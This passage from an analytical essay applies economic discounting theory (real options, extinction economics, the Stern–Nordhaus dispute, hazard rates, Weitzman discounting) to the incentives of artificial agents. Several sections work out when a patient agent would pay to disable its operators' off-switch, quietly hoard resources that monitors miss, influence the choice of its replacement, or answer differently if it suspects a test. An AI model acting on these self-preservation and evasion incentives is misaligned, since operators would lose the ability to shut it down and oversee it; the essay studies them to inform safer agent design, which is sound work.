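The last two rows show why a higher discount rate lowers the threshold in McDonald and Siegel's model but raises it in Pindyck's. McDonald and Siegel hold the project's growth rate fixed. Pindyck instead fixes the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, so a higher discount rate comes with faster growth. Lowering an artificial agent's γ doesn't change how fast anything in the world grows, so McDonald and Siegel's comparison seems the right one for such an agent.

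Even then, the impatient agent may wait longer. A higher discount rate reduces the gain from delay, but it also lowers V, the present value of the project's income. If income isn't expected to grow, V is the yearly income divided by the discount rate. The agent with a 4 percent rate commits once the project would bring in 8 percent of its cost each year, while the agent with an 8 percent rate waits until it would bring in about 13 percent.

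More uncertainty makes the option more valuable and its owner slower to use it. Pindyck suggests that this explains the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land, but spent less on developing it and produced less oil. A patient artificial agent could likewise gather resources it has no immediate plan to use, and an observer watching only for drastic actions would miss this.

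Waiting is less attractive if the opportunity might disappear. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a 4 percent annual chance that the project becomes worthless has the same effect on the investor's rule for when to invest as adding 4 percentage points to the discount rate. Pindyck notes that a firm may also have to invest quickly to act before a competitor does. A patient agent might therefore act early if it expected its operators to close off an opportunity.

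### Two irreversible choices in climate policy

In the landowner's case, only one of the choices was irreversible. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies a problem in which both are. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to emit less until people know how much harm it does. But a country that builds equipment to cut emissions can't get most of its money back if the harm turns out to be small, which is a reason to build less for now. The prospect of learning more therefore adds an option value both to emitting less and to delaying investment.

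In *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), early action has option value only if society might later want to take back past emissions and be unable to. If bad news would only lead people to cut emissions faster from then on, their earlier emissions haven't ruled out anything they would have chosen. Alistair and David Ulph make the related argument that irreversibility may not require lower emissions today, in a 1994 paper cited by Kolstad (1996) in *Uncertainty, Learning, Stock Externalities and Capital Irreversibilities*.

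In some simulations, the cost of unrecoverable investment matters much more than the permanent damage from waiting, but at least one that includes avoidable catastrophes has the opposite result. A higher discount rate weakens the case for early action either way, because the equipment costs money now and most of the damage comes later. Economists disagree strongly about which rate to use. An instruction to keep options open would be incomplete for an artificial agent in a case like this, since holding back can also have permanent effects.

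### Whose options?

The landowner makes the decision, learns the result and receives the benefits. Suppose instead that an agent decides whether to develop the site and keeps the income from development, while its neighbours get the benefit of 4 or 0 from leaving the site intact.

At γ = 0.9, developing now is worth 1.9 to the agent. If it waits, and develops only if the site proves worthless to the neighbours, it gets 0.45 on average and they get 1.8. Waiting gives the higher total, 2.25, but an agent that cares only about its own income will still develop immediately. This is true at any γ, because such an agent gets γ/2 from waiting and 1 + γ from developing now, so patience alone gives it no reason to preserve other people's options.

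Many valuable options also depend on keeping other people out. Pindyck traces firms' investment opportunities to patents and to ownership of land or natural resources, among other sources. McDonald and Siegel's most detailed case is a monopolist whose patent or trade secret protects it from competition. An off-switch is similar, but the option belongs to the operators, who keep it partly because they expect to learn more about the agent. If the agent disables the switch, it keeps its own options open by removing one of theirs. Designers who reward an agent for preserving options therefore need to specify whose options count.

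An agent that cares about what people will want later, but is unsure what that will be, has a reason to preserve their options as well. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) finds that uncertainty about future preferences can give powerful reasons for conservation, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as lowering the discount rate. Such an agent could be more careful about permanent losses than its γ alone would suggest. But this depends on the agent having the goal of meeting people's future wants, and a longer horizon wouldn't give it that goal.

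### Why an owner might hunt a species to extinction

In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that the sole owner of an animal population may make the most money by hunting it to extinction. Animals left alive are like savings that earn interest, because they breed. If each animal brings the same profit whenever the owner kills it, and the population can't grow by more than 5 percent a year, an owner with a discount rate above 5 percent does better by killing them all now.

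Less impatient owners keep some of the animals. In a common model, the growth rate per animal is g when animals are scarce and falls steadily to zero as the population grows to its natural maximum. The most profitable population to maintain is then ½(1 − r/g) of that maximum, where r is the discount rate. If g is 5 percent, an owner with a 1 percent discount rate keeps the population at 40 percent of its maximum. An owner with a 3 percent discount rate keeps it at 20 percent, and one with a discount rate of 5 percent or more keeps none.

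Extinction is profitable only if the owner can make money from even the last few animals. Scarce animals usually cost more to find, so the owner may stop before killing them all. Leaving more animals alive also makes later hunting cheaper, which raises the discount rate above which extinction is profitable. In the model, the owner values the species only for the profit from hunting it.

The starting population also matters. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch. They find that even when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial population is small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers species that need a minimum population to survive. If the initial stock is small enough,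 the owner does best to harvest it to extinction whatever the discount rate.

Economic histories of species declines give more weight to causes other than impatience. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) examines the near-extinction of the North American buffalo and the continuing decline of sharks. Buffalo numbers fell as the animals lost their habitat, then collapsed after a new tanning method created a market for raw hides. Rising incomes in Asia increased demand for shark fin soup. These cases don't depend on unusually impatient owners, although Clark's result shows that impatience can be sufficient for extinction.

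Impatience can sometimes help other species. *When a High Discount Rate Encourages Biodiversity* (Rowthorn and Brown, 2001) describes an economy in which a high discount rate leads people to preserve more land for wildlife, for example when they can readily substitute goods for species. A likely reason is that an impatient society builds up less capital, and so has less to gain from using land for production.

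In Clark's simple model, though, patience has the opposite effect from the one in the switch-off example, where only the agent with γ = 0.99 was willing to give up five units to disable the off-switch. If each step is a year and the population can grow by at most 5 percent a year, the agent with γ = 0.9 kills every animal, while the agent with γ = 0.99 keeps the population at about 40 percent of its maximum. Impatience weakens both the motive to hoard and the motive to avoid permanent damage. A designer who shortens an agent's horizon would need some other way to prevent that damage, such as penalizing the agent as soon as it causes the harm.

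### Different aims, similar plans

Suppose two planners run identical economies for a century. One wants as much steel as possible at the end and the other wants as much wheat. In the classical model, both spend most of the century expanding in whatever proportions make the economy grow fastest, and they switch to producing mostly steel or mostly wheat only near the end. Economists call the shared path a turnpike, after the American word for a fast toll road, because drivers between distant towns often do best to take one even if it means a detour at each end.

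Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, credit the original idea to Samuelson, who considered growth over a long period with given initial and final stocks. McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, proved turnpike theorems for an economy that changes over time, without assuming that it has a path of balanced growth. McKenzie used what economists call the value-loss method. In simplified form, with illustrative numbers, it works like this:

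1. Choose prices for the stocks so that, in every period, no plan does better than the turnpike when valued at those prices.
2. Any plan that is far from the turnpike loses value. Suppose it loses at least 1 unit in each period it spends there.
3. The planner may still have reasons to leave the turnpike, because of the stocks it starts with or the stocks it wants at the end. Suppose these reasons are worth at most 20 units in total.
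4. The best plan then spends at most 20 periods far from the turnpike, whether the horizon is 100 periods or 10,000.

The argument is weaker if the planner discounts heavily, because later losses then count for less. At γ = 0.99, a plan that loses 1 unit every period forever has a total discounted loss of 100 units, far more than the 20 units it could gain. At γ = 0.9 the loss is only 10 units, so the argument can't rule out a plan that never joins the turnpike. In economies with several goods and heavy discounting, the best plan may cycle forever.

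In the standard model with a single good, plans approach a turnpike at any positive γ, but the planner's patience determines how much capital it accumulates. Suppose output is the square root of capital, capital lasts for one period, and the planner's satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of consumption. When the end is far away, the best plan is to save a share γ/2 of output, which is 45 percent at γ = 0.9 and 5 percent at γ = 0.1. The more patient planner eventually maintains 81 times as much capital. If the planner with γ = 0.9 has no use for capital after the end, it still saves about 45 percent until the last five periods, when it saves 44, 43, 39, 31 and finally 0 percent. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* describes a version that requires the planner to leave a minimum amount of capital. Over a long horizon, this requirement would mainly affect the last few periods, and so would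 any other value a designer placed on what remains at the end.

These theorems resemble Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, since planners with different final aims accumulate much the same things, but they give a precise result for a narrower range of cases. The planners differ only in what they want at the end. They have the same technology and, where they care about consumption along the way, the same tastes, while Bostrom's thesis is about goals that may have much less in common. The planners also control their whole economy from the start, so the theorems don't show that they would take resources from anyone else. In the single-good example above, even a very patient planner stops building up capital at some level, because saving more would mean giving up too much consumption.

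An observer watching the steel and wheat planners halfway through the century would learn very little about their final aims. With a much shorter planning horizon, they might not have time to benefit from the turnpike. In that case, one would make steel and the other would grow wheat from the beginning, so the observer could tell them apart right away.

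## The climate dispute: what a discount rate is made of

The best-known dispute over the discount rate in climate policy followed a review that the economist Nicholas Stern published for the British government on 30 October 2006. Stern estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of 5 to 20 percent of world output every year, forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent a year. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had pioneered models that combine the economy and the climate, replied that this conclusion depended mostly on an unusually low discount rate. In Nordhaus's own model, the best policy starts gently and tightens over time.

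Stern's assumptions imply a rate of about 1.4 percent a year, though the review let growth, and so the rate, vary between simulations. Nordhaus's imply about 5.5 percent. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at 1.4 percent and $4,700 at 5.5 percent. Economists had to break the discount rate into its components to argue about this gap. Doing the same for artificial agents is useful because two agents with the same overall rate can have very different reasons to resist being switched off.

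### The Ramsey rule

Both sides used a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save. In this formula, a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now for two reasons. One is pure time preference, written δ. The other is that people will probably be richer next year, and an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one.

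The symbol η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With η = 1, a dollar does twice as much good for someone with half the income. With η = 2, it does four times as much. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Write the benefit of one more dollar to a person who consumes c as 1/c^η.
2. If consumption grows at a rate g, one more dollar next year brings a benefit of 1/(c(1+g))^η. Divide this by 1+δ, because it comes later.
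3. The discount rate r is the return that makes a person indifferent between a dollar now and 1+r dollars next year, so 1/c^η = (1+r)/[(1+δ) × (c(1+g))^η].
4. Cancel c and rearrange to get 1+r = (1+δ)(1+g)^η. When the rates are small, this is very nearly r = δ + ηg.

The discount rate is impatience plus the product of the growth rate and the strength of diminishing returns. Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about all three quantities.

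| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
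| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The dispute is only partly about impatience. If Nordhaus had been as patient as Stern, he would still have valued the loss at only $18,000, a fourteenth of Stern's figure. The rest of the gap comes from their different assumptions about how much richer people will be in a century and how much that should matter.

### The ethical case for a δ near zero

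Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Arthur Pigou had similarly written in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", and concluded that governments should act as trustees for people not yet born. Both saw impatience as a mistake people make about their own lives, and so as a poor guide to how much other people's lives are worth.

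Nobody thinks that a harm matters less the farther the victim is from the person who caused it, and the philosopher Derek Parfit saw no better reason to discount a harm for occurring later. Small discount rates also have extreme results over long periods. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that at a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a single day of Tutankhamun's life would matter more than the entire lives of everyone alive today.

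Stern accepted this reasoning and allowed a positive δ only because humanity might not exist to enjoy the benefits. A δ of 0.1 percent implies about a 9.5 percent chance of human extinction within a century, and Stern thought even that looked high. Nordhaus's 1.5 percent, interpreted the same way, would imply a chance of extinction above three in four.

The main reply from philosophers is that morality allows some partiality. Parents may put their own children first, so perhaps a generation may put its children ahead of its great-great-grandchildren. Andreas Mogensen has argued that such kinship could justify a positive δ. But kinship doesn't obviously weaken by a fixed percentage every year, and it would give a government little reason to discount harm to strangers alive today just because the harm will come later.

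The ethical argument doesn't directly apply to designing agents. A designer can believe that people in 2126 matter as much as people today and still give an agent a high δ, because δ determines what the agent will do on its own initiative for the sake of the future. If people remain in charge, they can look after the future themselves, and an agent that gives every century equal weight has a stronger incentive to overrule them when it thinks they are wrong.

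### The case for matching the market

Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that the model reproduced the returns seen in real markets. He thought economists should not choose them by moral reflection alone, because people reveal how they trade the present against the future when they save, borrow and invest. A chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in the 1990s called this the descriptive approach and Stern's kind of reasoning the prescriptive approach.

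The descriptive approach has a strong practical argument in its favor. A dollar invested at 5.5 percent grows to about $211 in a century, while one spent on a project that returns 1.4 percent grows to about $4. If both opportunities are available, people who care about the future should choose the first, however patient they are. But for the first to be available, somebody would have to keep the dollar invested for a hundred years and then pay the $211 to the people harmed by the climate, and no institution does this. Another weakness is that market prices reflect only the wishes of people alive to trade.

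A market-based discount rate also depends on which market it comes from. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the British Treasury, put the yield on inflation-protected government bonds at about 2 percent and the extra return on British shares at about 5 percent. An economist who takes the rate from markets could therefore defend anything from 2 to 7 percent, depending on the project's risk. Freeman and Groom think that economists often exaggerate the gap between market rates and those derived from welfare calculations, at least for safe investments. Their own welfare calculation gives a safe rate of 1.875 percent, very close to the bond yield.

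Nordhaus also ran the model with Stern's parameters, and the recommended carbon price rose roughly tenfold. He then kept Stern's δ of 0.1 percent but raised η to about 3, so that the discount rate again matched market returns. The recommended price fell almost to its original level. Near-term climate policy therefore depended heavily on the total discount rate and hardly at all on how much of it came from impatience. An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, by contrast, does depend on how the total is made up.

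*Remembering William D. Nordhaus* (Yohe, 2026) records that Nordhaus died on 30 October 2026, twenty years to the day after Stern's review came out.

### How much should a patient society save?

The best objection to a very low δ is that it would also commit people to saving a very large share of their income. Ramsey's 1928 paper gives an example, with invented but not absurd numbers, in which a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300. In the 1960s Tjalling Koopmans argued that nobody should choose a value of δ on principle before seeing how much saving it implies.

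Kenneth Arrow later put Koopmans's point more simply. Suppose that only the present generation can make an investment, and that every dollar it gives up brings a tiny benefit to each later generation. If δ is zero and there is no last generation, the total benefit of each dollar is infinite, so the present generation should give up almost everything it has.

Nordhaus used a similar example against Stern, in which scientists find a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in 2200. People today should pay up to 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it on Stern's assumptions, but only about 0.003 percent on Nordhaus's own.

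Partha Dasgupta applied the objection to the economy as a whole. Suppose capital always earns 4 percent, however much of it there is. The Ramsey rule then implies that consumption should grow at (4% − δ)/η a year, which requires the society to save a share (4% − δ)/(η × 4%) of its income. With Stern's numbers, that share is 97.5 percent. Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ of 0.1 percent but thought his η was too low. Raising η to 2 halves the saving rate, because a society that minds inequality more is less willing to make poorer people today save for richer people later.

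Stern replied that this calculation leaves out technical progress. If better technology will make later generations richer anyway, earlier ones have less reason to save for them. In the standard growth model, where returns fall as capital grows, the long-run saving rate is the share of income that goes to owners of capital multiplied by g/r. (This ignores wear and tear and population growth.) With a capital share of one third, Stern's parameters give a saving rate of 31 percent and Nordhaus's give 12 percent. Thirty-one percent is high for a rich country, but not ridiculous. The reply seems to answer the objection about the 97.5 percent figure, but it doesn't address the wrinkle, where the problem comes from a small benefit that never ends.

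Either model could describe an artificial agent. If an agent can rent more computers, run more copies of itself and earn as much from the thousandth copy as from the first, Dasgupta's model fits it. With a return of 4 percent per step, an η of 1 and a δ of 0.1 percent, the agent invests 97.5 percent of its income in expansion. With a δ of 3 percent it invests 25 percent, and at 4 percent or more it doesn't expand at all. Whether Clark's hunter left any animals to breed depended on the same comparison between a growth rate and a discount rate. If each further copy earns less than the one before, expansion slows even if the agent is very patient.

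### Official rates in the United States and Britain

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB asked for results at two discount rates, 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*).

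The Biden administration replaced both. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB proposed 1.7 percent in April 2023 and settled on 2 percent that November. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB planned to update the figure every three years and added lower rates for the distant future, falling to 1.1 percent. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4* reports that the new circular also explained when agencies could count effects outside the country. This matters for carbon emissions because most of the harm they cause occurs abroad.

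The change lasted little more than a year. President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 one. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, dates the order to January 2025. EDGI reports a legal objection to it under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. In April 2025, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also restored the 1992 guidance on public spending, which sets a standard rate of 7 percent.

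At a discount rate of 2 percent, a benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth $138,000 today. At 3 percent it is worth $52,000, and at 7 percent only $1,150. All three rates come from market returns, so the American argument has mostly been about which market's returns to use.

OMB publishes lower rates for other purposes. The rates in OMB (2026) run from 1.1 percent over three years to 2 percent over thirty, but they apply only to decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. The memo expressly excludes regulation and public investment.

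The choice of discount rate can turn a net saving into a net cost. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with its finding that these gases endanger the public. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the EPA's estimates for four scenarios. At a 7 percent rate, all four show net savings, from $89 billion to $680 billion. At 3 percent, they range from a net cost of $180 billion to net savings of $920 billion. A lower rate gives more weight to both later savings and later costs, so the range widens in both directions. In September the EPA also repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants, and it put the cost savings at $160 billion in present value, according to the GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*.

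Britain has moved the other way. HM Treasury based its rate on private returns until 2003, when it switched to a version of the Ramsey rule with an added term for catastrophic risk, which gave a rate of 3.5 percent. In November 2026 the government cut the rate to 3 percent, as recommended in a study by Freeman and Groom (University of York, 2026). The components of their recommended rate are quite different from those of the old one.

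| Part of the rate | Before the review | Freeman and Groom's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Diminishing returns × growth, ηg | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.875% |
| Chance of an economic disaster | none | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards bond yields, surveys and foreign practice | none | +0.125% |
| Risk term | 1%, for catastrophe | 1%, because benefits rise and fall with the economy |
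| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The last part kept the same value, but its meaning changed. Freeman and Groom found that the old 1 percent covered the end of society, the death of individuals and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. It could hardly have been the risk of extinction alone, since 1 percent a year would mean a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. They propose taking individual deaths out of the rate and counting obsolescence as a reduction in the project's expected benefits.

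Moving an item from the rate to the benefits in this way need not change the result. For years the Treasury discounted health benefits at 1.5 percent, on the grounds that a year of good health does not become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would use the normal rate and let the money value of health grow by about 2 percent a year, which gives almost the same result. Similarly, an agent with γ = 0.9 whose rewards grow by 11 percent at every step plans as though it did not discount at all. A designer who limits γ therefore also has to watch how quickly the rewards can grow.

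### Impatience and diminishing returns in an agent

A government's discount rate applies to money, but an agent's discount factor γ applies to reward, so γ corresponds to 1/(1+δ) rather than 1/(1+r). Diminishing returns are already part of the reward function, which determines how much reward the agent gets from one more dollar or computer.

Suppose tests show that an agent will give up a dollar this year only if it gets at least $1.055 next year. Assume that its resources grow by 2 percent a year and that it earns nothing while it is off. The test results fit both an agent with a δ of 5.5 percent whose reward is proportional to its resources (η = 0) and an agent with a δ of only 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7.

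How an agent's reward depends on its resources greatly affects what it would give up to avoid being shut down next year. If reward is proportional to resources, the agent's future is worth about 29 times its current yearly reward. With η at 2.7, reward levels off as resources grow. Once the agent is near its maximum reward, it earns almost the same amount each year, and its future is worth about 1,000 times its yearly reward. Such an agent may seem uninterested in getting more resources later, because it already has plenty, yet still have a very strong reason to keep running.

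Diminishing returns help with safety by making a well-supplied agent less eager for more, but they also make losses worse. Freeman and Groom subtract half a point from the safe rate because a society that might suffer a disaster has reason to save. The same motive can be much stronger in an agent. Suppose an agent with η = 2, no impatience and constant resources has a 1 percent chance of losing nine tenths of them before the next step. After such a loss, an extra unit would be worth 100 times as much to it as one is now. It would therefore give up 1.99 units today for a guaranteed extra unit at the next step. An agent designed to be satisfied with a modest amount could still gather large reserves if it thought its supply was insecure.

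### Hazard: the chance of ceasing to exist

Stern discounted the future because of a hazard rate, and this kind of discounting works very differently from impatience once the agent can influence the hazard.

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and has no pure time preference, but faces a 10 percent chance of termination after each step. Its expected reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent that earns the same reward and is certain to keep running, but has γ = 0.9, also values its future at 10. The two agents behave identically in choices that don't affect the chance of termination. For example, both prefer 1 unit now to 1.2 units two steps later, because the later reward is worth only about 0.97 to them.

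Now suppose each agent can pay to make itself safer. Cutting its hazard to 1 percent would raise the endangered agent's expected earnings from 10 to 100, so it would pay up to 90 units. The impatient agent would pay nothing, since it has no hazard to remove.

An agent can also be both endangered and impatient. Its value is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)), where h is the hazard rate.

| γ | Value with a 10% hazard | Value with a 1% hazard | Most it would pay for the reduction |
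|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Impatience limits how much an agent values its safety, because even an agent certain to survive values its future at no more than 1/(1−γ). A hazard, such as a chance of being switched off, doesn't impose this limit. If operators switch a patient agent off at random to keep its plans short, it will plan for the short term as long as it can't affect the switching, but it will also have a reason to give up a great deal to stop them.

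To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter could tell the agent that its chance of termination has dropped to 1 percent per step, then again offer it 1 unit now or 1.2 two steps later. The endangered agent should now wait, since the later reward is worth 1.18 to it, while the impatient agent should still take the 1 unit. The test works only if the agent believes what it is told, and a capable agent that suspected a test might choose its answer accordingly. Even so, the test can reveal a difference between the agents that offers of earlier and later rewards never will if the hazard stays the same.

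### Uncertain lifetimes and heirs

Menahem Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) shows how the risk of death affects saving. For a person who has no heirs to provide for and can't buy insurance, the chance of dying simply adds to impatience.

An annuity, which pays an income until the holder dies, can cancel the effect of mortality risk on saving. If the holder has a 10 percent chance of dying within the year, a fair annuity pays each survivor about $1.11 next year for every dollar put in, ignoring ordinary interest. A 90 percent chance of collecting $1.11 is worth about a dollar, so the holder saves as though death were impossible. Yaari showed that a person without heirs should put all their savings into annuities like this.

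An agent could be in a similar position if its budget grows for as long as it runs and returns to the operators when it stops. It would then save like an agent that faced no risk of shutdown, even though its own risk had not changed. It would also lose more by being shut down, which is presumably the opposite of what the operators want.

Yaari also considered people who care about what they leave behind. This case may be the most relevant to agents, because an agent's goal can outlast the agent. In the earlier example of shutdown at the next step, the agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 99 units to stay on, because its reward stopped when it did. If it cared instead about the work getting done, whoever did it, and a replacement would do 90 percent as well, it would give up at most 9.9 units to stay on, because that is all it would lose by being shut down.

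A long horizon is therefore less dangerous in an agent that is content to hand over its work. But the agent now cares which system replaces it. It would give up as much as 89 units to get this replacement instead of one with a different goal, so its incentive to interfere with shutdown partly becomes an incentive to interfere with the choice of the next system.

### Investing in patience

So far δ has been a fixed number. Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan dropped this assumption in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997). In their model, people can spend time and money, for example on schooling, to make future pleasures more vivid, which raises the weight they give to the future. People with more to look forward to gain more from this effort, so Becker and Mulligan expect wealth and good health to make people more patient, and patience to make people wealthier. Rich people do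 tend to be more patient, but that alone can't show whether wealth causes patience or patience causes wealth.

Greater patience adds more value when the hazard is lower. In the hazard table, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the value of the future from 5.3 to 9.2 with a 10 percent hazard, a gain of 3.9. With a 1 percent hazard, the same change increases it from 9.2 to 50, a gain of 41. A higher γ also increases the gain from reducing the hazard.

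An artificial agent wouldn't necessarily want to become more patient. The consumers in Becker and Mulligan's model count the extra weight on the future as a gain in itself, but an agent built to maximise reward discounted at γ = 0.9 uses that discount factor to judge every change, including a change to γ. If it switched to 0.99, it would later give up rewards it values now for rewards it now barely values. It therefore wouldn't give up any reward to make the switch, and might give up a little to avoid it.

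The developers, by contrast, sell the agent's work. If the most valuable work takes a long time to pay off, they gain by training the agent to give late results more weight, and they gain more the longer they expect it to run.

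## Uncertain horizons and groups of agents

The calculations so far used a single discount rate for each agent or economist. But nobody knows what return capital will earn two centuries from now, and a trained agent might have more than one horizon. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that averaging the results of discounting at several possible rates gives the distant future much more weight than discounting at the average rate. In markets, patient owners can gain a similar influence by saving more than everyone else.

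### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Suppose the right discount rate is either 1 percent or 7 percent a year forever, with even odds. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors instead of the rates. A payment of $1,000 in 100 years is worth $370 today at 1 percent and $1.15 at 7 percent, for an average of about $185. A single rate of 1.7 percent would give the same result. Averaging the rates instead would give 4 percent, which makes the payment worth $20.

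| Years until a payment of $1,000 | Value at 1% | Value at 7% | Average value | Single rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905 | $508 | $707 | 3.5% |
| 100 | $370 | $1.15 | $185 | 1.7% |
| 400 | $18.68 | almost nothing | $9.34 | 1.2% |

In Weitzman's proof, the discount rate between one distant year and the next is an average of the possible rates, each weighted in proportion to its probability times its discount factor. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, the weight on 7 percent falls from one half at the start to 0.3 percent by year 100. Delaying a payment from year 100 to year 101 therefore lowers its value by only about 1 percent.

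This result holds only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss set the rate at 1 or 7 percent afresh every year, the effective rate would stay at 3.9 percent. Cropper, Arrow and colleagues (2014) accordingly argue in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* for declining rates when future rates are uncertain but positively correlated. Weitzman also assumes that the project is small and that its payoff doesn't depend on how the economy turns out.

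In *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman applied the method to disagreement among 2,160 economists he surveyed. He found that their opinions varied enough to make the effective rate fall significantly over time, even if each believed in a constant rate. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls the very long-run outcome "a dictatorship of the patient", because impatient people give distant events almost no weight. But if the economists voted on a rate instead of having their opinions averaged, the median opinion could win at every date and the rate wouldn't fall.

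### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that a very similar argument gives the opposite answer. Suppose a project costs $100 now and pays $1,000 in 100 years. The payment is worth $185 today by Weitzman's method, so the project is worthwhile. But $100 invested at the uncertain rate would grow to either $270 or $86,772, an average of $43,521, so the project looks much worse than investing the money. Averaging future values gives an effective rate of 4.4 percent at 10 years, 6.3 percent at 100 and 6.8 percent at 400.

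Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle by taking account of how much an extra dollar is worth in each scenario. In their model, people learn the true rate just after deciding on the project, and then choose how much to save. If satisfaction is the logarithm of consumption, the example works out like this:

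1. People consume the same amount today in both scenarios, so a dollar today is worth the same in both.
2. By year 100, they consume 321 times as much in the 7 percent scenario as in the 1 percent scenario. An extra dollar is then worth only 1/321 as much to them.
3. Weighting the two future values accordingly, the $100 investment grows to the equivalent of $539, not $43,521.
4. The project pays $1,000, so it is better. Getting $539 for $100 is also the same rate of exchange as getting $1,000 for $185, so the two methods now agree.

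With other tastes the weights change, but the methods still agree and the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, objects that adjusting probabilities differently at each date could justify almost any discounting formula. In Traeger's account, falling and rising rates apply to different questions. Uncertainty about people's future wealth lowers the rate for a project with a known payoff. Uncertainty about a project's own return raises its average payoff over time, so a safe project needs a rising return to compete with it. Both effects make long-term payoffs more attractive than they would be without uncertainty. Szekeres (2017), in *Checking Gollier and Weitzman's solution of the "Weitzman-Gollier puzzle"*, rejects the resolution altogether, concluding from a similar model that Weitzman's method is wrong.

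### An agent with several horizons

Suppose training leaves an agent with two horizons, and it chooses by taking a weighted average of each option's value under both. It gives 99 percent of the weight to a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 1 percent to γ = 0.999. In the original switch-off example, where shutdown is ten steps away, surviving is worth 3.5 units of reward at the first discount factor and 990 at the second. The weighted average is 13.4, so the agent will give up five units to disable the switch. An agent with the average discount factor, 0.901, would value survival at only 3.6 units and decline. A weight of about 0.15 percent on γ = 0.999 is enough to change the decision.

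Tests with short delays would probably miss this, because over one step the mixed agent discounts by a factor of 0.901, barely different from 0.9. At 100 steps, however, it gives a reward about 340 times as much weight as an agent with γ = 0.9 does. A mixture with a wide enough spread of rates can reproduce hyperbolic discounting exactly, and mixtures in general can lead an agent to abandon its own plans.

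This reasoning carries over from economics only if the agent adds its horizons together. If it decides by majority vote among them, the impatient majority always wins. If the situation determines which horizon the agent uses, the agent might usually ignore the switch but occasionally be willing to give up 990 units to disable it. The mixture also has to persist. If the agent picked a horizon at random for each step of delay, it would always discount by 0.901 per step, just as the coin toss keeps the economist's rate constant. And the weights are meaningful only relative to a common scale of reward, because multiplying the patient part's rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 100.

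A designer's uncertainty about an agent's discount factor is different from a mixture of discount factors within the agent. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the agent has γ = 0.9 and a 1 percent chance that it has γ = 0.999. The most the agent would give up to interfere with the switch still averages 13.4 units, but neither possible agent has that limit. If interfering means giving up five units, the agent will almost certainly leave the switch alone, but there is a 1 percent chance that it would give up almost any amount. Running a thousand copies doesn't spread this risk if they all have the same horizon.

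### How the most patient come to own the capital

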